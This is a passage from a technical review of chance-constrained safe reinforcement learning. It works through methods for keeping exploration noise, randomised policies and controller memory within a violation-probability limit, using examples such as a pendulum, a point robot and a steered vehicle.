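The Mars and landing policies have an unresolved problem with their inputs in flight. In training, the network receives the average and spread of the states of 512 spacecraft, each of which uses its own exact state for feedback. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that a navigation filter could supply these inputs on a real mission. But the filter's spread measures uncertainty about one spacecraft's state rather than variation across many, so the network could output different gains. Storing the corrections and gains before launch might avoid this mismatch, although errors in the state estimate would still affect the feedback.

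Flight evidence is scarce. *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (Lu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 203 application papers, of which three report tests in orbit, covering two separate demonstrations. In one of these, *LeLaR* (2025), a controller trained entirely in simulation turned a small satellite. According to Lu and colleagues, it met its accuracy target of one degree per axis in all seven repeated trials, while the satellite's conventional controller did so in three of seven. With seven successes in seven trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 35%.

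## Keeping exploration noise within the risk bound during training

The car and spacecraft policies were trained in simulators, where a violation wastes only computing time. An agent that learns on a real machine can wreck it before training ends, so the chance constraint also has to hold for the partly trained policy, including its exploration noise.

With more exploration noise, the agent learns more about alternative actions, but the machine also exceeds the limit more often. In the one-step example, the command 0.8355 has a violation probability of 5% with execution noise alone. Adding exploration noise with the same standard deviation, 0.1, raises it to 12%. Less exploration noise slows learning, because smaller changes in the action have smaller effects on the reward, which are harder to distinguish from the other randomness in a run. If the standard deviation of the exploration noise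 is halved, the agent needs about four times as many runs to measure the same effect equally well.

One way out is to let the noise depend on how close the command is to the limit. Independent errors add in variance, so the 5% constraint holds at a command a as long as the standard deviation of the exploration noise satisfies

$$\sigma_{\text{explore}}\ \le\ \sqrt{\Big(\frac{1-a}{1.645}\Big)^2-0.1^2}.$$

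The agent can explore with a standard deviation of up to 0.15 at a command of 0.7, and up to 0.07 at 0.8. At 0.8355, execution noise alone brings the probability of a violation to the risk bound, so the agent cannot add any exploration noise.

### Okawa's limit on the noise

Okawa, Sasaki and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Exploration Method for Reinforcement Learning under Existence of Disturbance*, apply this idea to tasks with many steps and an imperfect model. Their per-step constraint requires the state to satisfy all of a set of linear limits together with probability at least 1 − α at every step, including during training.

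At each step a deterministic policy proposes an action μ(x), and the controller does one of three things:

1. If the state is safe and the limits leave room for noise, it executes μ(x) + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with mean zero and covariance Σ.
2. If the state is safe but the limits leave no room, it executes a conservative input without noise, which keeps the next state safe with the required probability.
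3. If the state is unsafe, it executes a prepared sequence of conservative inputs that brings the state back within τ steps with probability at least ξ.

To decide how much room there is, the controller predicts the next state with a linear model, x̂ = Ax + Bμ(x) + (average disturbance). For each limit, written hᵀx ≤ d, the noise covariance has to satisfy

$$\sqrt{h^\top B\,\Sigma\,B^\top h+h^\top\Sigma_w h}\ \le\ \frac{d-h^\top\hat x-\bar\delta}{z}.$$

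The left side is the standard deviation of the next state in the direction of the limit. It combines the exploration noise with the disturbance, whose covariance is Σ_w. The numerator on the right is the distance to the limit after subtracting δ̄, the largest error the linear model can make, and z is the number of standard deviations that must fit into that distance. If the inequality fails even without exploration noise (Σ = 0), the controller switches to the conservative input.

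### The limit worked through for a pendulum

Okawa and colleagues tested the method on a simulated pendulum, one metre long and weighing one kilogram, whose speed has to stay between −6 and 6 radians per second. The controller acts every 0.05 seconds, and each newton-metre of torque changes the speed by 0.15. The disturbance has a standard deviation of 0.1. The linear model leaves out gravity, which can change the speed by up to 0.735 in one step, so δ̄ = 0.735. With v for the predicted speed, the condition for the upper limit becomes

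$$\sigma_{\text{explore}}\ \le\ \frac{1}{0.15}\sqrt{\Big(\frac{6-v-0.735}{z}\Big)^2-0.1^2}.$$

The value of z is derived from α = 5% in two stages. A pendulum that leaves the safe range may need τ = 2 steps to return, so each departure can cause two unsafe steps. The method therefore limits the chance of leaving at any one step to about half of α, or 2.5%. It then uses the union bound to divide this between the upper and lower limits, which gives 1.27% each, or z = 2.24. Over the 100 steps of an episode, the limit on each side falls to 0.78% and z rises to 2.42, to cover the small chance that the pendulum fails to return to safety (the return succeeds with probability ξ = 99.98%).

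| Predicted speed | Largest noise at the first step | Largest noise at the last step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.7 | 14.5 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 5.1 | none (conservative input) | none (conservative input) |

Noise here means the standard deviation of the torque, in newton-metres. It is kept small near the limit mostly because the model is crude. At a predicted speed of 5, a model that included gravity would permit noise of 2.9 at the first step instead of 0.42. With noise of 0.42, the risk at the upper limit reaches 1.27% only if gravity pushes toward the limit with its full force. If gravity contributes nothing, the limit is more than eight standard deviations away.

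The conservative input also requires a large torque, because it brakes the pendulum to roughly zero speed in a single step. From a speed of 5, this takes about 33 newton-metres, nearly seven times the greatest torque that gravity exerts on the pendulum. The theory puts no limit on the input, but a real motor has one. A weaker motor would need a gentler fallback and an earlier switch to it.

The 95% guarantee applies to each step separately. If every step only just meets its requirement, a 100-step episode has about a 13% probability of staying within the limits throughout. The actual probability should be much higher, because the worst model error rarely occurs, but the guarantee does not ensure this.

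### What the method has to know

The agent needs no safe starting policy and no earlier data, but the designer has to supply quite a lot:

- the matrices A and B of the linear model
- a bound on the model's error for every possible state and input, both for one step and for the steps of a recovery
- the mean and covariance of the disturbance, which must be Gaussian and uncorrelated with the exploration noise

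The controller must also observe the state exactly. If the disturbance is larger than the designer believes, the true risk can exceed α, just as it can when a simulation uses the wrong noise model.

The method also requires the input to affect each limited quantity within one step (hᵀB ≠ 0), which rules out many useful constraints. In the pendulum model, torque affects the speed within one step but the angle only a step later, so the method can limit the speed but not the angle. A limit on a robot's distance from a wall often has the same problem.

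Okawa and colleagues combined the method with DDPG, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and trained it on the pendulum and on a simulated robot arm with two driven joints, in ten runs of 100 episodes each. They compared it with their own 2020 method, which does not account for disturbances and falls back on an input of zero. Both methods learned to lower the cost, but only the new one kept the share of safe states at or above 95% at every step. The old method was easy to beat here because the disturbance raised the pendulum's speed by 0.5 per step on average, and an input of zero does nothing to resist that.

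### Correcting the whole distribution

Okawa's controller keeps the policy's proposed action whenever the risk bound allows some noise, and otherwise discards it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control* (Pfrommer, Gautam and colleagues, 2021) adjusts the proposal instead. The policy proposes a Gaussian distribution over actions, and a "safety guide" searches for the closest Gaussian that meets the chance constraint. The guide can shift the mean, shrink the spread or both. The agent then samples its action from the corrected distribution.

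The guide plans 15 steps ahead with a known linear model. Only the first action is random, and the later ones are fixed in advance. At each predicted step, the state must be safe with probability at least 1 − α, and the plan must end in a region from which the system can stay safe indefinitely. Pfrommer and colleagues rejected sampling for this test because it would need too many samples when α is small and would make the optimisation nonconvex. They used the Gaussian formula and the union bound over the limits, much as Okawa did, which leaves a convex problem that standard software can solve.

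The stated guarantee is that T training steps contain at most αT unsafe states on average. With α = 1% and a million steps, that allows an average of 10,000 unsafe states. The guarantee is based on a probability of α that a sampled action makes the plan unsafe. However, the guide limits the risk at each of the 15 predicted steps separately, so by the union bound the probability of a violation somewhere in the plan could be up to 15% when α = 1%. After such an action, the next planning problem may have no solution, and the guide then relaxes its constraints. The guarantee therefore also requires assuming that planning stays feasible.

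In a simulation of a drone moving in a vertical plane, the method produced no violations in a million training steps, far fewer than its bound allowed. The researchers had shrunk the safe region slightly to leave a buffer. The simulated drone was exactly linear and had no disturbance, so the sampled actions were the only source of risk.

The guide takes a lot of computing, so Pfrommer and colleagues also penalise the policy for the size of each correction. They prove that an optimal policy for this penalised objective no longer needs the guide. In the tests, the policies flew full episodes of 250 steps without it. Those results cover only the five best-performing of ten training runs, so they do not show how often training fails to produce a policy that can fly without the guide.

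### Learning the risk without a model

Both methods need a model of the dynamics. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards*, replace it with two learned functions. One, V(x), predicts the probability of a future violation from state x. The other, A(x, u), predicts how much action u changes that probability. In its simplest form, the constraint on each action is

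$$A(x,u)\ \le\ \alpha-V(x).$$

If the risk bound α is 20% and the predicted risk is 10%, the agent may take an action that raises the risk by at most ten percentage points. If the predicted risk is already 30%, the action must lower it by at least ten points. If a proposed action doesn't meet this requirement, a numerical search adjusts it step by step until it does.

This lets the agent take more risk when it hasn't used all the risk it is allowed, but the guarantee is only as reliable as the two predictions. The agent learns them from its own transitions, including violations, so they are least reliable early in training, when it most needs them. Chen, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that without a model, no method can rule out failures during training. Their proof concerns expected risk and asymptotic safety.

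They tested the method with α = 20%, including 50 runs of a real robot arm that had to pick a fruit while avoiding an obstacle. The arm averaged 0.24 collisions per run, compared with 3.6 for PPO without a safeguard, but it succeeded in only 62% of runs, compared with 86% for PPO. It is unclear from these numbers whether the arm met the 20% limit, because the twelve collisions could have happened in twelve different runs (24%) or in a few runs with several each.

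In a simulated reaching task, tightening the risk bound α from 20% to 5% barely lowered the cost rate, from 0.0032 to 0.0028, but reduced the average return from −138 to −196. In this task, α adjusts how cautious the policy is more than it measures the probability of a violation.

### Blending in a safe action

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, propose a simpler correction, called AutoSafe. A conventional controller supplies a safe action, and the agent executes a weighted average,

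$$a\ =\ (1-w)\,a_{\text{learned}}+w\,a_{\text{safe}},$$

where the weight w is between 0 and 1. Raising w moves the average action towards the safe one and also multiplies the covariance of the exploration noise by (1 − w)². Noise therefore fades as the machine approaches danger, without a separate rule for it.

Cao and colleagues derive the smallest weight that would meet a chance constraint. Let the safety margin be a number that is negative when an action is unsafe, with mean m and standard deviation s under the learned policy and value m_safe under the safe action. If the margin is Gaussian and changes linearly between the two actions, and the learned policy is too risky on its own, the weight is

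$$w\ =\ \frac{zs-m}{m_{\text{safe}}-m+zs},\qquad z=\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha).$$

For example, if m = 0.1, s = 0.1 and m_safe = 0.3, the learned policy alone has a 16% chance of an unsafe action. For α = 5%, z is 1.645, and a weight of only 0.18 on the safe action lowers that chance to 5%.

AutoSafe does not use this formula when it runs, because Cao and colleagues consider online estimates of s unreliable. Instead, the safe action's weight follows a fixed type of curve that rises from 0 in clearly safe states to 1 at the boundary. The agent learns how sharply the curve should rise to earn more reward. Halfway to the boundary, a gentle curve gives the safe action a weight of 38%, and a sharp one gives it 8%. The calculation does not use α, so safety depends on the conventional controller, which takes over completely at the boundary.

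In four simulated tasks with five training runs each, AutoSafe had no violations. On a three-dimensional drone task, a method that uses the same kind of fallback but switches to it abruptly earned a return of 17.5 and averaged 50 violations per run, while AutoSafe earned 741. Cao and colleagues explain that after an abrupt switch the executed action no longer depends on the policy, so the agent learns little about how to avoid the next switch. On the simpler task of regulating blood glucose, abrupt switching was as safe as AutoSafe and earned a slightly higher return.

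| Method | What it samples | What it computes by formula | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okawa and colleagues | Exploration noise | The largest permitted noise | Each step is safe with probability 1 − α |
| Pfrommer and colleagues | An action from the corrected distribution | The risk limits for the nearest safe Gaussian | At most αT unsafe states on average in T steps, if planning stays feasible |
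| Chen, Zhao and colleagues | Transitions that train the risk predictions | Nothing; a search corrects the action | Safety in expectation and in the long run, if the predictions are accurate |
| Cao and colleagues | The learned action | The weight on the safe action | No probability; the fallback controller keeps the system safe if its model holds |

Each of these methods uses the shape of a Gaussian, a learned prediction or a trusted controller instead of estimating the violation probability from many sampled errors at each decision. They avoid this sampling because an agent in training has to act immediately and repeat the calculation after every change to its policy.

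### Switching the noise off

Removing the exploration noise after training changes the violation probability again. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, study how large the change can be. They treat the random policy as a deterministic one plus noise, train it with a Lagrange multiplier, and deploy the deterministic part alone. Their constraints limit expected costs. For each expected cost J, they use the bound

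$$\big|J_{\text{without noise}}-J_{\text{with noise}}\big|\ \le\ L\,\sigma\sqrt{d},$$

where σ is the size of the noise, d is the number of action components, and L measures how fast the cost can change when the actions change. For noise on the actions, L also depends on the length of the run. A designer can instead add noise to the policy's parameters once per run, in which case d is the number of parameters, which may be large for a neural network.

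A violation probability is the expected value of a 0-or-1 indicator, so the bound can also apply to it if the probability changes smoothly with the actions. Execution noise makes this change smooth. Without it, the probability would jump from 0 to 1 at the limit, and no finite L would exist. In the one-step example, which includes execution noise, the probability changes by at most 3.99 per unit of command, so switching off exploration noise of 0.05 can change it by at most 20 percentage points. At the command 0.8355, switching off the exploration noise lowers the probability from 7.1% to 5%.

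In that example the deployed policy is safer than the one in training, so a designer who enforces 5% with the noise on gives up some reward. The deployed policy can also be less safe. Suppose a robot heads straight for a thin post, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres pushes it to one side or the other. The robot hits the post only if it is within 0.1 metres of the centre line, which happens in 16% of runs and so meets a limit of 20%. Without noise it hits the post every time. Some problems also require a final policy that is deliberately random.

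Montenegro and colleagues prove that the last noisy policy in training approaches the best one that meets the constraints, which is more useful than a guarantee about the average of all the policies along the way. The proof assumes that training cannot get stuck far from the optimum. Halving the error takes roughly 16 to 64 times as many samples, depending on how favourable the problem is. Less noise narrows the gap between the noisy policy and the deterministic one that is deployed, but it makes each gradient estimate less precise. Because some gap remains, the final test on fresh runs should use the deterministic policy.

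### Fewer falls without a risk limit

Some methods are designed to make failures rare during training without setting a limit on their probability. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) studies walking robots with a separate recovery controller, which takes over whenever the robot leaves a region the designer considers safe. Leaving this region is usually harmless, but a fall ends the run and could damage a real robot.

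The recovery controller complicates learning, because the agent did not choose all the actions in its data. SafeExplorer still counts the reward from the whole run, but computes the policy's gradient only from the actions the policy chose:

$$\nabla_\theta J\ =\ \mathbb E\Big[\,R\sum_{t}\mathbf 1\{s_t\ \text{in the region}\}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

where R is the return. The recovery actions drop out because they do not depend on θ. The gradient is correct for the combination of policy and recovery controller, and Daneshmand and colleagues expect the recovery controller to stay active after training.

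In simulated training, standard PPO fell about 255 times as often as the method with a recovery controller on HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner), 43 times as often on Ant (a four-legged robot), and 21 times as often on a model of the Unitree Go1 robot dog. The benefit depends on how good the recovery controller is. On Ant, 8.7% of recoveries ended in a fall, more than 40 times the rate on HalfCheetah.

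SafeExplorer is designed to minimize falls, but it does not enforce a chance constraint. The designer does not choose an α, and the safe region grows on a preset schedule regardless of the rate of falls. Okawa's limit, by contrast, depends directly on the noise. In the pendulum example, raising the standard deviation of the disturbance from 0.1 to 0.2 would stop all exploration at a predicted speed of 5.

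## A point robot that chooses at random between two actions

Designers usually switch exploration noise off after training, but under a chance constraint the best policy may still have to act at random. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Flipping-based Policy for Chance-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that the agent needs at most two actions in each state and a weighted coin flip to choose between them.

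Suppose that α is 10% and that the agent has two actions. The cautious one earns a reward of 1 and is safe 99% of the time. The bold one earns 5 and is safe 60% of the time. An agent that always takes the same action has to be cautious, so it earns 1. An agent that takes the cautious action with probability w meets the constraint if

$$0.99\,w+0.60\,(1-w)\ \ge\ 0.90 ,$$

which requires w to be at least 0.30/0.39, or about 77%. By being bold the other 23% of the time, the agent earns 1.92 on average.

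A Lagrange multiplier alone does not find this mixture. The bold action earns 4 more and adds 39 percentage points of risk, so the two actions are equally good at λ = 4/0.39 ≈ 10.26. The best policy always chooses the bold action when λ is below that value and the cautious action when λ is above it. The violation probability of a deterministic policy therefore jumps between 40% and 1% and never settles at 10%.

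### Why two actions should be enough

Shen and colleagues require that, from any safe state, the system stay safe for the next T steps with probability at least 1 − α. This joint constraint over a moving window is weaker than a limit on a whole run. With α = 10% and T = 10, a run of 100 steps could include a violation with probability up to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

For a state s, let Q(s, a) be the expected return if the agent takes action a now and follows the optimal policy afterwards, and let P(s, a) be the probability that it then stays safe for T steps. The agent looks for the probability distribution μ over actions that solves

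$$\max_{\mu}\ \int Q(s,a)\,d\mu(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \int P(s,a)\,d\mu(a)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

With continuous actions, this is a search over infinitely many unknowns. The theorem reduces it to two actions and a weight:

$$\max_{a_1,a_2,w}\ wQ(s,a_1)+(1-w)Q(s,a_2)\quad\text{subject to}\quad wP(s,a_1)+(1-w)P(s,a_2)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha .$$

The proof is easiest to see on a graph where each action is a point, with its violation probability on the horizontal axis and its return on the vertical axis. A random choice between actions gives a weighted average of their points, so the possible results fill the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the points. The best permitted result lies on the edge of that area. Everywhere on the edge is either at one action's point or on a straight line between two of them, so two actions are enough even if thousands are available.

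The graph also shows when choosing at random doesn't help. Suppose there were a third action with a reward of 2 and a violation probability of exactly 10%. Its point would lie above the line between the other two, which passes through 1.92 at that probability, so the agent should always take it. With a reward of 1.8, the point would lie below the line and the agent would never need the action. Choosing at random also doesn't help when α is zero, because every action the agent might choose must then be completely safe.

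The theorem assumes that the set of actions is closed and bounded and that the reward and the safety limit are continuous. It also assumes that the next state depends continuously on the current state, the action and a random disturbance, and that the system has zero probability of touching the edge of the safe region without crossing it.

The proof has a gap, however. It improves the choice in one state, keeping the rest of the policy fixed, but doesn't show that the other states still meet their own constraints. Suppose that a corridor with a 5% risk leads to the state in the example, that there is no risk afterwards, and that the window is two steps long. If the agent takes the full 10% risk in the second state, a robot entering the corridor stays safe with probability 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, which is below the required 90%. The agent can therefore take a risk of only 5.3% in the second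 state, where it earns 1.44 instead of the 1.92 given by the theorem. If several such constraints are tight at once, the best policy may need more than two actions in a state.

A similar argument works without this gap if each point on the graph is a complete policy. Schmid and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under a joint constraint on a whole run, the agent can act optimally by choosing at random between two deterministic policies before the run starts. Their algorithm solves the problem for a trial value of λ and repeatedly narrows the range containing the right value. It ends with one policy that is slightly too risky and one that is safe enough, and mixes them to meet the limit.

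### One toss per run or one at every step

Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2024), in *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming*, distinguish a policy drawn at random before the run from one that draws a new action at every step. The two can have very different probabilities of a violation. In the earlier two-step example with a limit on total cost, the probability was 50% when the robot chose at random once, before the run, and 25% when it chose again at each step.

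The practical algorithm of Shen and colleagues trains several ordinary policies with different risk limits, then uses a linear program to find the two policies, and the probability of choosing each, that give the highest average return within the overall risk limit. The linear program averages the returns and safety probabilities of whole runs, which is correct if the agent chooses between the policies once per run. But the published algorithm chooses again at every step. If one policy passes an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, switching between them at every step could steer the robot into it.

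### The point robot

Shen and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated point robot that moves from (0, 0) to (15, 15) on a plane. Two circular danger zones, each with a radius of 2.5, lie in the way, with a gap of only 0.59 between them. The robot commands a velocity, and the simulator adds execution noise with a standard deviation of 0.6 in each direction, which makes the gap risky. The reward is higher the closer the robot is to the goal, so a detour earns less reward.

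To get deterministic policies with different levels of risk, the researchers enlarged the danger zones by a safety margin, planned paths around them, and trained a neural network to imitate the plans. They repeated this for several margins and ran five sets of 1,000 simulations for each network. At a violation probability of 17%, the deterministic policy took the detour and had a mean reward of 0.87, while the random policy had a mean reward of 1.83. The random policy sometimes went through the gap, and made up for the risk by taking a wider detour the rest of the time.

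The advantage of choosing at random ended when the allowed violation probability reached about 22%, because a deterministic policy could then use the gap too. For example, if the gap has a 22% risk and a wide detour has 2%, a robot with a 17% limit can use the gap in three runs out of four. The two distinct routes suggest that the robot makes one random choice per run, although the published algorithm would make one at every step.

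The reason for the gain is more certain than its size. The researchers used a rule of thumb to find the deterministic policies, so a better deterministic policy might earn more than 0.87 at the same risk, which would make the gain smaller.

### Safety Gym tests a different constraint

Shen and colleagues also tried the method on two Safety Gym tasks, in which a simulated point or car has to reach goals while avoiding hazards. They combined policies from four existing algorithms, including constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which limits the size of each policy update. Mixing the policies increased the reward exactly where the curve of reward against the cost limit bent upwards, as expected from the graph of points.

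These algorithms limit the expected cost, however, so the tests did not set a tolerated violation probability. The cost limits were between 40 and 180, and cost in Safety Gym is roughly the number of unsafe steps. To relate expected cost to violation probability, the researchers counted collisions in windows of 3, 10 and 30 steps. Policies with a higher expected cost generally collided more often, but the data came from only 25 trajectories, and the researchers acknowledge that the curves were unstable. The tests support the claim that mixing can earn more reward for the same average cost, but they don't show that it can keep a violation probability below a chosen α.

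### What discounting does to the limit

In theory, Shen and colleagues connect the two constraints through a surrogate that existing algorithms can handle:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{i}\,\mathbf 1\{s_i\ \text{unsafe}\}\Big]\ \le\ \alpha .$$

Without the discount factor γ, this would guarantee the joint constraint by the union bound. Shen and colleagues argue that the surrogate still works if γ is large enough and the window T is short enough, because unsafe steps after the window also add to the sum and can make up for the discount.

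That argument requires every policy to keep some risk after the window, but a robot that parks safely at its goal has none. Suppose its first step is unsafe with probability 10.1% and all later steps are safe. With γ = 0.99, the discounted sum is just under 0.1, so the policy meets the discounted constraint even though its probability of a violation is above the 10% limit.

The error is tiny here but grows with the length of the window. An unsafe step within the window has a weight of at least γ^T, so the surrogate guarantees only that the violation probability is at most α/γ^T. For α = 10%, this gives:

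| Window | Guaranteed limit, γ = 0.99 | Guaranteed limit, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 11.1% | 10.5% |
| 30 steps | 13.5% | 11.6% |
| 100 steps | 27.3% | 16.5% |
| 230 steps | none | 31.7% |

The Safety Gym experiments used γ = 0.995 for safety. Shen and colleagues recommend a value close to 1 but give no formula for choosing it. A designer can also correct for the discount by lowering the limit in the surrogate from α to αγ^T. For a 30-step window with γ = 0.995, the designer would train with a limit of 8.6% to guarantee a limit of 10%.

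### Six million samples for one update

A larger γ has a price in samples. Shen and colleagues give a theorem for one policy update based on N sampled transitions, where a transition is a single step from one state to the next. Training uses a stricter limit than the real one, and m is the margin between the two. The theorem says that the updated policy meets the constraint with probability at least

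$$1-\exp\!\big(-2N\,m^2\,(1-\gamma)^2\big).$$

With m = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, a confidence level of 95% requires

$$N\ =\ \frac{\ln 20}{2\times 0.05^2\times 0.01^2}\ \approx\ 6\ \text{million}.$$

The number is so large because the discounted sum can add up unsafe steps over a long future. Estimating the sum to within 0.05 requires estimating the probability of an unsafe next step to within 0.0005. The requirement rises to 24 million transitions with γ = 0.995 and to 600 million with γ = 0.999. The margin also has to be smaller than α. For α = 1%, a margin of 0.005 would multiply each of these numbers by 100.

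The Safety Gym experiments collected 40,000 steps per training epoch. With that many samples, γ = 0.995 and a margin of 0.05, the theorem gives a confidence level of 0.5%, which is practically no guarantee.

Even six million transitions would not be enough to justify the stated confidence. The proof bounds the probability that one particular unsafe policy passes the sampled test, but training uses the same samples to choose among many policies. This selection problem is why fresh test runs are necessary. Correcting for just a million candidate policies with the union bound would raise the requirement from 6 million to about 34 million transitions, and a neural network can represent far more than a million policies.

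Testing a finished policy directly takes much less data. By the same inequality, about 600 independent runs are enough to show with 95% confidence that the true violation rate is at most five percentage points above the observed rate. At 100 steps per run, this takes 60,000 transitions.

### Who bears the risk of the coin

An obvious objection to this kind of random policy is that once it selects the bold action, the controller takes a known 40% risk under a constraint of 10%. In 1,000 runs of the opening example, the agent takes the bold action about 231 times, and those runs account for 92 of the 100 expected violations. A supervisor who checked the risk after the random selection would stop all of those runs.

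One can reply that the designer asked for a limit on the average risk, and the policy meets it. Every chance constraint averages over conditions that differ between runs. A drone with a 10% limit may face a 40% risk of a violation on the windiest days and almost none on calm ones.

This reply is reasonable when one party bears all the losses, such as a company that pays for its own damaged drones. It is much weaker when different people are at risk in different runs, because a passenger on a bold run gains nothing from caution on the other runs. The comparison with wind doesn't help much either, because the designer chose to add the coin toss but can't choose the wind. When different people are at risk, I would rather apply the limit after the toss, which would rule out the bold action.

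*Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) formalises the objection. It studies a constraint that must hold again at every step, even under the worst transition probabilities the designer considers possible. Mixing a risky action with a safe one can satisfy this constraint on average before an action is drawn, but the constraint fails one step later whenever the risky action is drawn. Every action in the mixture must therefore be acceptable by itself, so randomising brings no benefit.

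The same issue can arise when a robot doesn't choose its actions at random. *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (Arief, Akarma and Irfan, 2026) studies a warehouse robot that can drive through an area where people work or take a longer way around. The algorithm follows a deterministic policy in each run, then adjusts the weight on contacts. The best policy is generally a mixture, so the robot meets its contact limit on average over time, but individual policies can exceed it. The average limit therefore gives little protection to a worker who is there only on the days when the robot follows a riskier policy.

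### What the controller has to remember

The best policy may also depend on the past. Under a joint constraint, a run fails at its first violation, and later violations make no difference. The best policy therefore avoids an obstacle before the first collision and ignores it afterwards, so the right action at a given position can depend on whether the robot has already collided. Schmid and colleagues add a binary variable to the state to record whether the run has been safe so far, and under their constraint the agent needs no other memory. A limit on accumulated cost requires more memory, so Lu and Yi let the policy depend on information about the trajectory as well as the current state.

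*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) extends this approach to runs that never end. Such a run can meet a joint constraint only if the risk of a first violation falls quickly enough, for example because the disturbances die out. The state includes the binary variable and a marker that equals 1 only at the first violation, so the marker's expected sum is the probability of ever violating the constraint.

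A third variable stores the current discount, γ^t. It is necessary because the method discounts costs but not violations. As time passes, a given saving in cost counts for less while the penalty for a first violation stays the same, so the best policy becomes more cautious.

Cordiano and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle that had to drive around a rectangular obstacle with a collision probability of at most 10%. From one starting point, the learned controller hit the obstacle in 4.5% of 200 runs, at an average cost of 528. Predictive control based on 25 sampled disturbance sequences hit it in 17% of runs, at a cost of 672. The learned controller took 0.01 seconds per decision, while predictive control took 2.94 seconds on average.

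After a collision, the learned controller took the lowest-cost path to the target, as the theory predicts. Collisions were too rare for this behaviour to explain the controller's lower average cost, although Cordiano and colleagues say it does. Even if the runs with a collision had zero cost, the others would have averaged 553, far below the predictive controller's 672. The predictive controller's short planning horizon and ten-second time limit probably explain more of the difference.

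The learned controller was less reliable from other starting points. The researchers tested 185 of these with 500 runs each. The collision rate was above 10% for 17 of them, and the highest was 71%. The researchers attribute such deviations to approximation errors and limited training data.

They also claim that a deterministic policy is enough once the state includes the three extra variables. The proof assumes that the violation probability settles as λ converges, which need not happen. In the opening example, λ can approach 10.26 while the policy keeps switching between a 1% and a 40% risk. The only deterministic policy that meets the limit earns 1, so a policy with memory may still need to choose at random.

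### Vehicles that stay at home

Schmid and colleagues (2026) describe controllers that abandon some runs to reduce cost, and demonstrate this behaviour in a simulated vehicle with steering noise. The controller commands a speed and a heading, and the heading has a random error with a standard deviation of about 6 degrees. The vehicle must have at least a 60% probability of reaching a target within 15 steps without entering an unsafe area. The cost is the sum of the commanded speeds.

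The standard controller minimises the average cost of all runs, including failures. The alternative, which the paper calls safe-optimal, minimises the cost of successful runs and ignores the cost of the rest. The researchers computed both by dynamic programming and ran 1,000 simulations of each in four environments:

| Environment | Failed runs, standard | Successful runs, standard | Failed runs, safe-optimal | Successful runs, safe-optimal |
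|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.96 | 16.38 | 6.85 | 16.23 |
| Wall with a slit | 0.68 | 16.23 | 6.75 | 14.31 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 | 13.30 | 6.83 | 12.63 |
| Round obstacles | 0.73 | 9.21 | 4.10 | 7.04 |

Under the standard controller, the failed runs had costs below 1 because the vehicle mostly stayed near its starting point. Changing the required success rate changed the share of abandoned runs but not the cost of successful ones. Choosing at random between going and staying would produce the same pattern. Under the safe-optimal controller, the failures came from real attempts, such as steering close to an obstacle to shorten the route.

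The safe-optimal controller has to track the cost it has accumulated so far. If its average cost were taken over all successful runs, it could lower that average by crashing whenever a run became too costly. Schmid and colleagues prevent this by excluding very high-cost runs from both the cost and the required success rate, so the controller gains nothing by making them fail. Tracking the accumulated cost expands the problem from 2,500 grid positions to 562,500 states, and solving it for one value of λ took between 80 and 110 seconds.

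Reinforcement learning avoids the grid, but here it took 91 to 132 minutes. The agent learned slowly because it was rewarded for success only at the end of a run. The researchers therefore first trained it to succeed as often as possible, then adjusted λ until the success rate was about 60%. Its successful runs had a higher cost than those from dynamic programming in three of the four environments. In the environment with the slit, it never learned to use the shortcut and took the long way around.

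## Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization: bounding risk from the mean and variance of cost

The simulated vehicle learned slowly because its only reward for success came at the end of a run. A violation record has the same weakness, and it is almost always 0 when violations are rare. If a policy violates its limit in 0.5% of runs, about nine in ten batches of 20 runs contain no violation. The agent can't tell from such a batch which actions to change, even if several runs came very close to the limit.

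Some researchers therefore estimate risk from the costs themselves instead of counting violations. If the limit applies to energy, for example, every run uses some energy, and a run that used 149 units against a limit of 150 is a useful warning even though it isn't a violation.

### From Cantelli's inequality to a constraint

Let the total cost C have mean μ and standard deviation σ. For any k > 0 and t ≥ 0, a run with C ≥ μ + k also has (C − μ + t)² ≥ (k + t)². Markov's inequality then gives

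$$\Pr(C\ge\mu+k)\ \le\ \frac{\mathbb E[(C-\mu+t)^2]}{(k+t)^2}\ =\ \frac{\sigma^2+t^2}{(k+t)^2}.$$

The right side is smallest at t = σ²/k, which gives Cantelli's inequality:

$$\Pr(C\ge\mu+k)\ \le\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+k^2}.$$

Now set k = d − μ, the distance from the mean to the cost limit, and require the right side to be at most α. Rearranging gives

$$\mu+\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}\;\sigma\ \le\ d .$$

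Any policy that meets this condition also meets the chance constraint, whatever the shape of its cost distribution. The price is a wide margin between the mean and the limit, here in standard deviations:

| α | Cantelli, any distribution | Average of the worst α share, Gaussian costs | Exact chance constraint, Gaussian costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.36 | 2.06 | 1.64 |
| 2% | 7.00 | 2.42 | 2.05 |
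| 1% | 9.95 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| 0.1% | 31.61 | 3.37 | 3.09 |

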